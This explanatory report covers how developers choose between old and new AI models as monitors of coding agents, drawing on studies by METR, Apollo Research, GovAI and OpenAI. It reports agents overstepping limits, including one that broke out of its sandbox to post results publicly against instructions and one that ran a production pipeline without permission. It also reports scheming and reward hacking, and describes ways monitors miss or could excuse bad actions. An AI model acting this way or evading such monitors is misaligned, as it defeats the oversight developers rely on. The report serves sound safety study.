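# Choosing Among Successive AI Models as Monitors When New Ones Keep Arriving

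## What a monitor is, and what must be decided when a new model arrives

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and scores how suspicious or harmful they are. Developers want monitors because they increasingly hand work to agents, which are models that write code, run commands and work for long stretches with nobody watching each step. An agent may make serious mistakes or, worse, work against the people who deployed it.

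In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research institute GovAI describes how AI companies usually monitor the agents they use internally. Separate models review transcripts of what the agents did and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then read the flagged cases, judge whether they matter and choose a response. GovAI studies offline monitoring, in which all of this happens after the agent has acted, but other monitors run in real time and can block an action. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on oversight, including audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents.

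A grader, or judge, does a closely related job. It scores another model's output to evaluate that model or to supply the reward in its training. Anthropic defines a grader more broadly, as any logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, which includes ordinary test scripts. A grader that is itself a model raises the same problem as a monitor, because newer models keep arriving.

OpenAI alone released five models in seven weeks of 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, according to *OpenAI API models*, a list kept by the software-tracking site endoflife.date. Any of these models could in principle serve as a monitor, so whoever runs the monitoring must repeatedly choose between an incumbent (a monitor already in use, with a track record) and a newcomer (a newly released model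 proposed for the job).

### From transcript to alarm

A transcript is the complete record of an agent's attempt at a task: its outputs, tool calls (commands to other software), reasoning and intermediate results. Some monitors receive only part of it. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors to detect scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers do not share, and removed the agent's reasoning from the transcripts given to the monitors. They did so because written reasoning can misstate what drives a model's behaviour, training can make it illegible, and future models may not write any.

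There are also reasons to let monitors read a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, argues that models which think in human language offer a rare chance to spot the intent to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. The evaluation nonprofit METR measured the benefit in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), in which agents worked on a software task while also carrying out a hidden side task, and monitors tried to notice. With GPT-5 as the agent, monitors caught 52% of the successful side tasks when they could not see its reasoning and 80% when they could. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the reasoning helped much less, perhaps because METR had only summaries of it or because monitors caught that agent very often even without it.

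Storf and colleagues define a monitor as a model paired with a prompt, so a new model under the old prompt is a new monitor, even if nothing else in the system changes. Their monitors write out some reasoning and then rate how suspicious the transcript looks with a whole number from 1 to 10. When a monitor refuses or returns no usable score, the researchers record a 5. This could matter when one model replaces another. If alarms start at 7, a new model that refuses more often than the old one will let more transcripts through, and the recorded scores will look ordinary.

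A monitor raises an alarm only when its score reaches a set number, called the threshold. Whether an action raises an alarm can therefore depend on which model scores it, as a case from Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows. An agent told to fix a bug and write tests ran an entire production pipeline, making changes to live data that were hard to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored this 2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored it 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 and GPT-5.5 7. Apollo's reference score is 8, but it was produced by combining several models, so it is not a definitive measure of severity. With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 raises an alarm and Sonnet 4.6 does not, although Sonnet 4.6 had correctly identified the violation.

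So a threshold is specific to one monitor. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, Apollo's product Watcher uses a threshold of 7 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the two models also fill different roles there. METR chose each threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of innocent runs. For one pairing of monitor and agent, the resulting threshold was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

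Two rates describe how well a monitor performs at a given threshold: recall, the share of truly bad cases it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) also found a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms across the 22 models it tested as monitors.

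Calculating either rate requires knowing which cases were bad. A trusted verdict on whether a case was bad is called a label. Some labels come from human review. Others come from planted cases, which are bad transcripts that somebody makes or inserts on purpose, so the right verdict is known in advance. Planted cases are the only practical way to get many bad examples when real ones are rare, but GovAI notes that detection rates on synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

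### A week of transcripts

Suppose a developer's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a week, and 20 of them are seriously bad. The current monitor, A, has 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so it catches 16 of the 20 and misses 4. It also flags 1% of the 99,980 harmless transcripts, or about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers open about 1,016 cases a week, of which about one in 64 is seriously bad.

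Because of that ratio, Storf and colleagues say the false-positive rate determines whether a monitor is usable. At METR's rate of 5%, the same developer would face about 5,000 false alarms a week.

Now a new model comes out. As monitor B, it shows 90% recall on planted cases at the same 1% false-positive rate. If this holds in real use, B will catch 18 bad transcripts a week, two more than before, with the same 1,000 false alarms. That halves the misses, from 4 to 2.

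The value of the upgrade depends on how B performs on live traffic. If its recall on real cases turns out to be 75%, it would catch 15, fewer than A. If its recall holds up but its false-positive rate is 2%, reviewers would have to read another 1,000 false alarms to find the 2 extra cases. A week of live running wouldn't show which monitor is better. If A has an independent 80% chance of catching each bad case, it will catch 18 or more in about one week in five by luck alone. The developer also sees only the catches, because the bad transcripts that both monitors missed look like all the other unflagged ones.

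### Why the incumbent cannot stay for ever

Keeping A fails as a standing policy, despite its appeal when we know A's record and typical behavior and are so uncertain about B.

The simplest reason is that A may become unavailable. Many monitors run on models that another company hosts, and hosts withdraw models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms on November 30, 2026, and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice for generally available models, but warns that it may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026. Storf and colleagues offered their best prompts, paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as baselines for future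 work, but Anthropic retired the model less than nine months after their paper appeared.

A provider can also withdraw a model while it is in use. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) was comparing 12 models as graders of student essays when the provider of one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, classed it as a legacy model and cut off access between the Portuguese and English halves of the study. Sunkavalli noticed because every grader periodically rescored the same 12 essays, and this one returned nothing. The rescoring was also meant to detect less obvious changes, because several of the model names on the platform were aliases that the vendor could point at a different model. A developer who uses such an alias may therefore end up with a different monitor without changing anything.

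A developer that holds its own model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can avoid all of this, but the agents will still improve. METR compared models by time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model can complete about half the time. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer time horizons got more of them past a given monitor. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the share of side tasks that went uncaught tracked the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. This is early work, as METR says, with six main tasks, nine side tasks, and little effort to bring out the best in either agents or monitors. If the pattern is even roughly right, monitor A's 80% depends on last year's agents as well as on A, and it will gradually fall as stronger agents take over the work,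 even if A stays the same.

Older monitors can fall far behind newer ones. In METR's tests, GPT-4 Turbo gave a probability of zero to a run in which the agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding security holes. GPT-5, used as a monitor, caught nearly every successful run of that kind.

### The options for a newcomer

The developer has several options between keeping A forever and switching to B on release day. It can ignore B, which requires nothing now but leaves it knowing nothing about B when A is no longer available. It can also shadow-run B, having it score live cases without acting on the scores. OpenAI gives similar advice to customers who must migrate, telling them to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, latency and cost before switching. Such a comparison shows where A and B disagree, but the developer needs labels to find out which was right.

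The developer can also add B to the monitors in use, so that reviewers receive alarms from both A and B, or combine the two scores into one and give B more weight as its record grows. It can replace A with B as the monitor that raises alarms, perhaps keeping A running in the background for comparison. Or it can retire A, after which further comparison is possible only if someone has kept A's scores on a fixed set of cases.

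Online learning, the branch of machine-learning theory about making predictions on a stream of cases and learning from each result, has long studied how to give more weight to whatever has done well. The field calls any source of predictions an expert, so A and B would be two experts. After each labelled case an expert incurs a loss, a number that measures how wrong its prediction was. Regret is the total loss of the combined system minus the total loss of the expert, or sequence of experts, it is compared with. Suppose the combined system has a total loss of 12 over a quarter. If B alone would have had a loss of 10, the regret against B is 2. If using A until October and B afterwards would have had a loss of only 7, the regret against that sequence is 5, and the sequence is the more demanding comparison when new models keep arriving. Some algorithms keep regret small, but they learn only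 from labelled cases, and in the running example almost no unflagged transcripts ever get a label.

### Ability, comparability and trustworthiness

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they retire old models because they are launching "safer and more capable models". A model B that fits this description may not be better than A in every way that matters to a monitoring team. The team has three properties to check, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

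Ability is how well a monitor tells bad cases from harmless ones. The claim that B has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate is about ability. Even for ability, a general benchmark result is only indirect evidence, because a model can be good at writing software but mediocre at judging whether another model's software hides something.

Scores from A and B are comparable if a 7 from B means the same as a 7 from A. A new model can be more able than the old one without its scores being comparable. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several open-weight models grade the same machine-learning research proposals. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, the gap between scores for clean and flawed proposals widened from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations, so the new version told them apart better. It was also more lenient overall, by about 0.3 standard deviations,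 so anyone who kept the old pass mark would have passed more of the same proposals. These models were grading research proposals, not monitoring agents, but a threshold works the same way in both. If B gives lower suspicion scores than A across the board and the alarm stays at 7, B can rank transcripts better than A and still catch fewer of the bad ones. B's figures in the running example hold only if someone has already set a new threshold for it.

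Trustworthiness, by contrast, means that a monitor reports what it sees as well as it can, including when the case is real and the stakes are high. A monitor that could tell planted cases from real ones, and was lenient on some of the real ones, would score the same 90% on planted cases as an honest monitor of equal skill. People disagree about whether to expect such behaviour from a given model, and more planted cases of the same sort will not settle the question.

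How much each property matters depends on which option the developer takes. Shadow-running B risks very little, since its scores have no effect. If B joins A and either can raise an alarm, B can't undo any of A's 16 catches, and a bad B mostly wastes reviewers' time. Averaging the two scores is riskier because it requires comparability, and because a low score from B can pull the average below the threshold on a transcript A would have flagged. Replacing A requires the most trust in B, because if B misses a certain kind of transcript, no other monitor will flag it.

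## How AI laboratories choose and change their monitors

In March 2026 OpenAI said it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its own coding agents. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the monitor reviewed each session after it ended, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning. It checked for behaviour that conflicted with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. OpenAI put its coverage at 99.9% of internal coding traffic and said that the more serious cases reached reviewers within 30 minutes. The missing 0.1% came mostly from bespoke or local set-ups. At the same rate, the developer with 100,000 transcripts a week would leave 100 of them unmonitored, and switching to a better monitor would not reduce that number.

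### The most powerful model as monitor

OpenAI said that it monitored with its most powerful models, which in March meant GPT-5.4 Thinking. This comes close to a rule that a stronger model replaces the current monitor as soon as it arrives. The rule is incomplete because a new model could take over on release day, before anyone had compared it with the old one on any transcripts.

If the newest model is both the agent and the monitor, and it has started to scheme, it might not report itself. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring accepted this concern but still thought it best, on balance, to rely mainly on the strongest models. One reason was that the misbehaviour OpenAI was finding mostly came from an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. The researcher added that several monitors, some of them older models, read every trajectory (the full sequence of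 an agent's actions).

So OpenAI was adding new monitors while keeping at least some of the older ones. How much the older models protect it depends on whether their alarms go directly to a reviewer or the newest model makes the final decision.

As evidence that the March monitor worked, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case that employees independently reported, plus others. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose employees report only the 3 most blatant of a week's 20 bad transcripts. A monitor that flags those 3 matches the employee reports whether its recall is 15% or 100%. A newer model would probably match them too, so this test would not help in choosing between the two.

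### A change of monitor in mid-2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company changed how it monitored one model and how it tested the change. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it also did things that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted them to a public code repository. OpenAI paused access to the model.

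Many of the existing controls evaluated one action at a time. An agent working for days can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The March monitor also read whole sessions, but only after they ended. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

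Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Another reviewer might have given a higher rating to one of the misses, a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out.

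Replaying real failures is a sensible test, and much better than checking against employee reports, but it has weaknesses as a comparison between the old and new monitors. The agent does not always repeat the same bad action in a replay, as OpenAI acknowledges, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The company gives no counts. Every case came from a situation in which the agent had already misbehaved, so the replay provides little evidence of how often the new monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has kept tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Unless OpenAI has rerun the replay, the result applies to an earlier version of the system.

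The choice of test cases can also favour one monitor. Here OpenAI tested the new safeguards on the kind of failure that had prompted it to build them, which probably inflated their results. Test cases can also favour the older monitor. If a developer builds its test set from bad transcripts that the older monitor A flagged, A scores 100% by construction, and the newer monitor B can at best match it, even if B would catch many cases that A misses.

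In its account, OpenAI does not name the model behind the new monitor, so an outsider can't tell whether the improvement came from a better model or from giving the model more to read. OpenAI also gives no rule for when a newer model should replace this one.

### The layered system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise patterns in the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. According to *Rogue AI agents*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the probes inspect every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent produces and escalate worrying signals for closer investigation. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 an investigative agent and layer 3 an automated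 investigation.

OpenAI labels these layers by their function, and different layers can use different models. The decision to replace a monitor can therefore be made separately for each layer. A probe is trained on a particular model's activations, so a new agent generally needs new probes even if the rest of the system stays the same. A reviewer that reads transcripts is less tied to a particular agent, so the developer can keep it when the agent changes or replace it while keeping the same agent.

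However, a new reviewer changes what the later layers receive. Suppose monitor A is the reviewer and passes its 1,016 flagged cases a week to an investigative agent. If B replaces it with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the investigator will receive about 2,018 cases a week, nearly twice as many, but only 2 more bad transcripts. If B is more lenient than A, the investigator will never see some of the cases that A would have sent, and even a more capable investigator can't catch those. The developer therefore has to test the whole chain with B in it, as well as B alone.

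OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams (people who deliberately try to defeat a safeguard) look for weaknesses. Each method gives a developer different evidence for choosing between A and B. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only cases that a person or system noticed. Simulated attacks can cover disasters that have never happened, but are less realistic. Of the four methods, only an audit could find a real case that both A and B missed, because it can include traffic that nobody flagged.

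Changing monitors also affects OpenAI's assessment of its agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of the company's ways to measure alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. If the share of flagged sessions halves in the month when a new agent and a new monitor both come into use, the agent may be behaving better or the monitor may be more lenient. The developer can't tell which unless the old and new monitors have both scored some of the same sessions.

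A poor choice of monitor need not be a disaster, because monitoring is only one of several protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also covers sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and work on the models' alignment. A developer whose monitors are falling behind can also slow down the agents while it improves the monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend monitoring to more of them.

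### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a real-time monitor called auto mode that allows or blocks the agent's next action, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*. Apollo tested auto mode in a pilot and published the lessons in July 2026.

A real-time monitor has to answer before the agent can continue, so a new model that judges better than the old one might still be too slow. Speed matters less for an offline monitor. The form of the answer also matters. Apollo Research contrasts its own prompts, which ask for a severity score from 1 to 10 for a full trajectory, with the binary prompts of real-time monitoring. If a new model's scores are systematically low, the team can lower the threshold, but a model that answers only yes or no leaves the team to rewrite the prompt or accept the model's judgment of what is dangerous.

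Anthropic also monitors its internal agents offline, and it tests those monitors with planted cases in the form of synthetic attacks. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many reach a human. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript. Suppose monitor A flags 16 of 20 attacks and the filters discard a quarter of those, so reviewers see 12. If monitor B flags 18 but the filters handle its style of report less well and discard a third, reviewers still see 12, though the published figure has risen from 80% to 90%.

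GovAI knew of no companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about offline monitoring of their internal agents. Google DeepMind has published work on a related problem, detecting people who misuse its models. The January 2026 issue of *AI safety at the frontier*, a monthly research digest, compared that work with a similar system from Anthropic. According to the digest, both systems run activation probes first and pass doubtful cases to a language model. Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using a single middle layer of the network and only the user's input. Anthropic's probes detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using all the layers and both the user's input and the model's reply.

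Neither system targets agents with goals of their own, so the results do not show how well either company would catch one. But the design reduces the compute needed to change models. If probes pass on 2% of 100,000 transcripts, the language model reads only 2,000. A developer can then more easily run a second model on the same 2,000 for comparison, though this would give no information about the other 98,000.

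### Costs, refusals and withdrawn models

Monitoring already takes a noticeable share of the computing budget. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI uses 20% more computing during development because of monitoring. The article also calls this a fifth of a cluster, but 20 units added to 100 make up a sixth of the total. If most of the extra computing goes to models that read transcripts, shadow-running a new model on all the traffic could take nearly as much again.

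The developer could shadow-run B on a sample instead. A 5% sample of the weekly traffic is 5,000 transcripts, but on average it will contain only one of the 20 bad ones, and in about one week in three it will contain none. From a sample this small, the developer can learn quickly whether B gives the reviewers too many false alarms, but will need a very long time to learn whether B catches more bad cases.

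Close investigation costs far more. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR used AI models to help it examine about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on this, or about $300 per transcript, though some of the money must have gone on the 1.2 million file fragments the agents left on a message board. At the same rate, investigating 1,016 flagged cases would cost over $300,000 a week. Few developers would pay that for a monitor whose alarms are 98% false, which is a good reason to screen alarms with cheaper layers first.

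Keeping an old model as a second opinion doesn't always save money. GPT-4 cost more per token than GPT-5, although a newer model can cancel some of the saving by writing more reasoning.

A new model may also refuse to act as a monitor. Hall and Thompson reran a monitoring test that METR had published in October 2025, adding several newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the logs, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 refused. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

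A developer who replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 but kept that prompt would have had no working monitor. If the system recorded refusals as middling scores, as Storf and colleagues did, the monitor would stop raising alerts. The developer could easily detect this failure by counting refusals separately or planting a few blatant cases every day. It would not show up in general benchmark scores.

Developers that rent their monitors face deadlines too. They can choose when to switch by pinning a version, which means requesting a specific dated release instead of an alias, but only until the host retires the model. Anthropic's minimum notice is 60 days. In the running example, about 170 seriously bad transcripts would pass through in that time. That would be enough for a fair comparison of A and B if the developer could find most of them, but it sees only those that a monitor flags or an audit finds.

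OpenAI and Anthropic hold their own models' weights, so they can keep an old monitor running for as long as they are willing to pay for it. OpenAI relies on this when it uses older models alongside the newest one.

### What outside bodies ask for

GovAI concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough for outsiders to assess how effective their offline monitoring is. It wants companies to report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also wants the synthetic attacks to be realistic.

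These figures would be much better than employee reports. Measuring the whole path from attack to escalation would expose the problem with the filters, for example. But GovAI's list does not include the monitoring model's name, a new measurement when that model changes, or a stated standard that a new model must meet before it replaces the current one. A company could report excellent figures for monitor A in January, switch to B in February and still satisfy every item on the list until its next report.

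The recommendations in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, would shorten that gap. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, cover the monitoring of internal agents, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI released five models in seven weeks that autumn, a pace that would put about nine releases between one quarterly report and the next. The paper's recommendation for continuous assessment therefore matters more for changes of monitor than its reporting schedule does, because evaluators already inside the company could examine a switch when it happened.

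*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), from Apollo Research, proposes six claims about a developer's monitoring for such evaluators to test. One is that monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent that began operating inside the company beyond its developers' control. A third is that the monitors themselves are trusted.

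Only some of the evidence for these claims still applies after a change of model. The evidence on coverage applies if B receives the same traffic as A, but the evidence on capability does not carry over because it came from tests of A. Trust in A does not automatically extend to B either. monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so an evaluator may be dealing with a monitor that nobody outside the company has used.

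Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. They will examine whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Detectability depends partly on which monitor reads the reasoning, so the evaluators may have to reassess this if OpenAI changes monitors during those four months.

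## Whether newer models make better monitors

OpenAI's preference for its strongest models depends on the assumption behind most upgrades that a newer model will tell bad transcripts from harmless ones better than the model it replaces. The assumption clearly holds for models released several years apart. A monitor and its replacement are usually released only a few months apart, and over that interval the newer model is better on average, but with enough exceptions that a developer who upgrades often should expect to encounter one.

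### Monitors several generations apart

METR's side-task tests used monitors ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Catch rates rose with the monitor's time horizon. The monitors' written reviews give some idea of what the older ones got wrong.

Part of the gap came from transcript length rather than judgment. About 23% of runs were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo to process, and METR gave each of these a suspicion score of zero. A developer could fix this by splitting transcripts into pieces. Other failures were oversights. For example, GPT-4o missed that an agent had stopped halfway through a machine-learning task to solve an unrelated combinatorics problem.

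Monitors fairly often noticed the bad behaviour and then excused it. When an agent downloaded a tool for finding security holes, GPT-4o reasoned that this might be part of the agent's assigned task, which was to extract a secret from another model. GPT-5 also excused an agent that slipped an odd phrase about a password into its notes, searched the file to confirm it was there, and then added it again. GPT-5 called the note-taking benign and scored the run 0.03, below the alarm threshold of 0.12. METR thinks a person would probably have been suspicious.

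A monitor has to notice what happened and then judge how bad it was. Noticing seems to improve quickly from one generation of models to the next, but judging severity may improve more slowly.

METR's numbers are too rough to separate models of similar strength. Even with 120 innocent runs, a threshold that flags 5% of them depends on only about six runs, and in the worst cases the uncertainty in a monitor's results spanned about 50 percentage points. *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), in which monitors questioned the agent as it worked, is consistent with METR's results. Questioning cut side tasks by 27 points when the monitor was the more generally capable of the two models and by 13 when it was the less capable, though the uncertainty ranges overlap and the paper claims no causal effect.

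### Sixteen models on the same transcripts

Apollo Research's July 2026 calibration study comes closest to testing upgrades directly. In it, 16 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored 2,904 transcripts of coding agents. Apollo started with real coding sessions, some its own and some from a public collection. An AI editor inserted a failure at a chosen severity, and a filter removed transcripts that no longer looked plausible.

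The failures fell into five types: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and a broad category of security flaws and actions beyond the agent's authority. Each monitor received the whole transcript and a rubric for the relevant type, but no hint of what the editor had inserted or where. It then scored severity from 1 to 10.

Apollo compared these scores with reference scores in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the monitor's ranking of the transcripts matches the reference ranking, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between the monitor's score and the reference score. An accurate ranking is enough for a team whose reviewers read the worst 50 transcripts each week, but a team whose alarm goes off at a fixed score of 7 needs accurate scores.

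On average, newer and larger models did better on both measures. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the transcripts best, with a correlation of 0.90, and Claude Sonnet 5 came close at 40% of the cost. GPT-5.5 ranked them slightly less well but had the lowest absolute error, so the best monitor depends on how the team uses the scores.

The effects of release date and model size are hard to separate here. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano belong to the same generation as GPT-5.4, yet Apollo advises against using either of them alone. When Apollo turned on extended reasoning, the rank correlation of the small models rose by 0.06 to 0.09, while the frontier models barely changed. A developer who compares a small current monitor without reasoning to a new model with reasoning may therefore attribute a gain to the new model that came from the setting.

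The clearest exception to the trend was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose absolute error was about as large as much smaller models'. It often scored how well the agent had completed the task instead of looking for violations, and it gave low scores to moderate and serious violations. Apollo recommends the older Gemini 3 Flash as the best cheap monitor, at four cents a transcript, and advises against 3.5 Flash. A developer who always moved to the latest Flash model would have replaced Gemini 3 Flash with 3.5 Flash.

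Averages also hide differences between types of failure. A single monitor's rank correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between types, and its absolute error by up to about 0.9 points. Unwanted deletions were easier to score for nearly every monitor, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. Gemini 3.5 Flash was especially weak on ignored instructions and personal data. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did well on all five types, so these differences matter most to a developer choosing among cheaper models.

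Strong new models still make mistakes that older ones avoid. In one transcript, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the reference score of 2, but GPT-5.5 gave the transcript a 7. The same two models disagreed about the agent that ran a production pipeline without permission, and in that case GPT-5.5 was much closer to the reference. If scores of 7 or higher triggered an alarm, GPT-5.5 would catch the pipeline run but also waste a reviewer's time on the token.

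AI models produced the reference. Several of them scored, reviewed and corrected each transcript, knowing what the editor had inserted, and Apollo adjusted the process until it matched the researchers' judgment in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. That is a reasonable safeguard, but a monitor still does well in this study by agreeing with the reference models, whether or not they are right, and a monitor closely related to some of them could score higher than it should.

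The study has two other limits for the developer with 100,000 transcripts a week. Only 45 of Apollo's transcripts had a severity of 10, so the study provides little evidence about the catastrophic cases that a developer most wants to catch. A rank correlation measured on transcripts with inserted failures is also weak evidence about false alarms on the 99,980 harmless transcripts. Monitor B could have the better correlation and still flag 2% of harmless transcripts while Monitor A flags 1%.

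### Errors that run in families

Apollo also checked whether the monitors made the same mistakes. It measured the gap between each monitor's score and the reference for every transcript, then correlated these gaps across pairs of models. The correlation reached 0.78 within the Claude family and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. The rankings of transcripts by Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 matched each other more closely (0.93) than any model's ranking matched the reference.

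Some of this agreement could come from errors in the reference scores. If the reference score for a transcript is wrong, every accurate monitor will differ from it in the same direction. But that would raise the correlations between families as well as within them, so it can't easily explain why monitors from the same family agree more.

Keeping the old monitor after an upgrade within a family may therefore add little. In the running example, monitor A misses 4 of the week's 20 bad transcripts and B, with 90% recall, misses 2. If B is A's direct successor, its 2 misses are probably among A's 4, in which case running A alongside B would add nothing. If B comes from another company, it might catch all 4 that A missed and miss 2 that A caught, so running both would catch all 20. B has the same recall in both cases, so it is an equally good replacement for A.

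In Apollo's tests of ensembles, which average the scores of several monitors, combining different models beat running one model several times, because repeated runs cancel a model's random variation but not its consistent biases. The best pair, GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8, reached a rank correlation of 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. All of the best ensembles combined models from different families. However, Apollo used the same transcripts to choose these ensembles and to measure them, which inflates their scores, and even the measured gain over Opus 4.8 alone is small.

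Cost is a better argument for mixing models. Apollo found that averaging two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. Its recommended cheap pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, costs 4.4 cents a transcript, against 42 cents for Opus 4.8. At 100,000 transcripts a week, that is $4,400 instead of $42,000. Apollo recommends this pair even though GPT-5.4 Nano is a poor monitor by itself, because it builds worst-case scenarios out of routine actions. So a new model that isn't good enough to replace the current monitor may still be worth adding to it.

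### The best set-up changes with the model

So far A and B have differed only in the model. A monitor also includes a prompt and a procedure, and a procedure that suits one model may not suit its successor. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested five models with five monitoring strategies on two types of task. In the simplest strategy, direct monitoring, the model reads the transcript and scores it. The others involve interrogation or debate. In blind debate, the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the transcript.

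The paper measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31, more than half the distance between guessing and perfect ranking. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less from any strategy. The paper concludes that elaborate strategies help stronger models more, but its examples suggest that the largest gains may go to mid-strength models, which can follow a good argument but can't reliably construct one from a raw transcript.

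Testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 by direct monitoring alone would make GPT-4o look much worse than it can be. A developer that had built a debate system around GPT-4o and then put GPT-5 into it would keep paying for debaters that GPT-5 may not need. A fair comparison lets each model use the set-up that suits it. The best strategy also varied with the type of task, and the paper tested only two types, so a developer can't simply copy its choices.

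A new model may also need different inputs. *No One Monitor Fits All* found that the agent's reasoning could mislead judges on reward-hacking tasks, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what the task intended. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also found that, in three test environments, monitors often did better with less information. These results seem to conflict with METR's finding that monitors caught GPT-5 far more often when they could read its reasoning. This may be because METR's agents sometimes mentioned the hidden task outright in their reasoning, while an agent that is reward hacking can make its shortcut sound sensible.

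Whether a model has been trained as a monitor can matter more than how new it is. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* reports that a trained version of Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, detected scheming better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small commercial models, all of which were only prompted. Larger recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better than the trained Qwen model but cost more. A developer who has trained A as a monitor shouldn't expect an untrained newer model to beat it unless that model is near the frontier.

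### Judging where there is little to check

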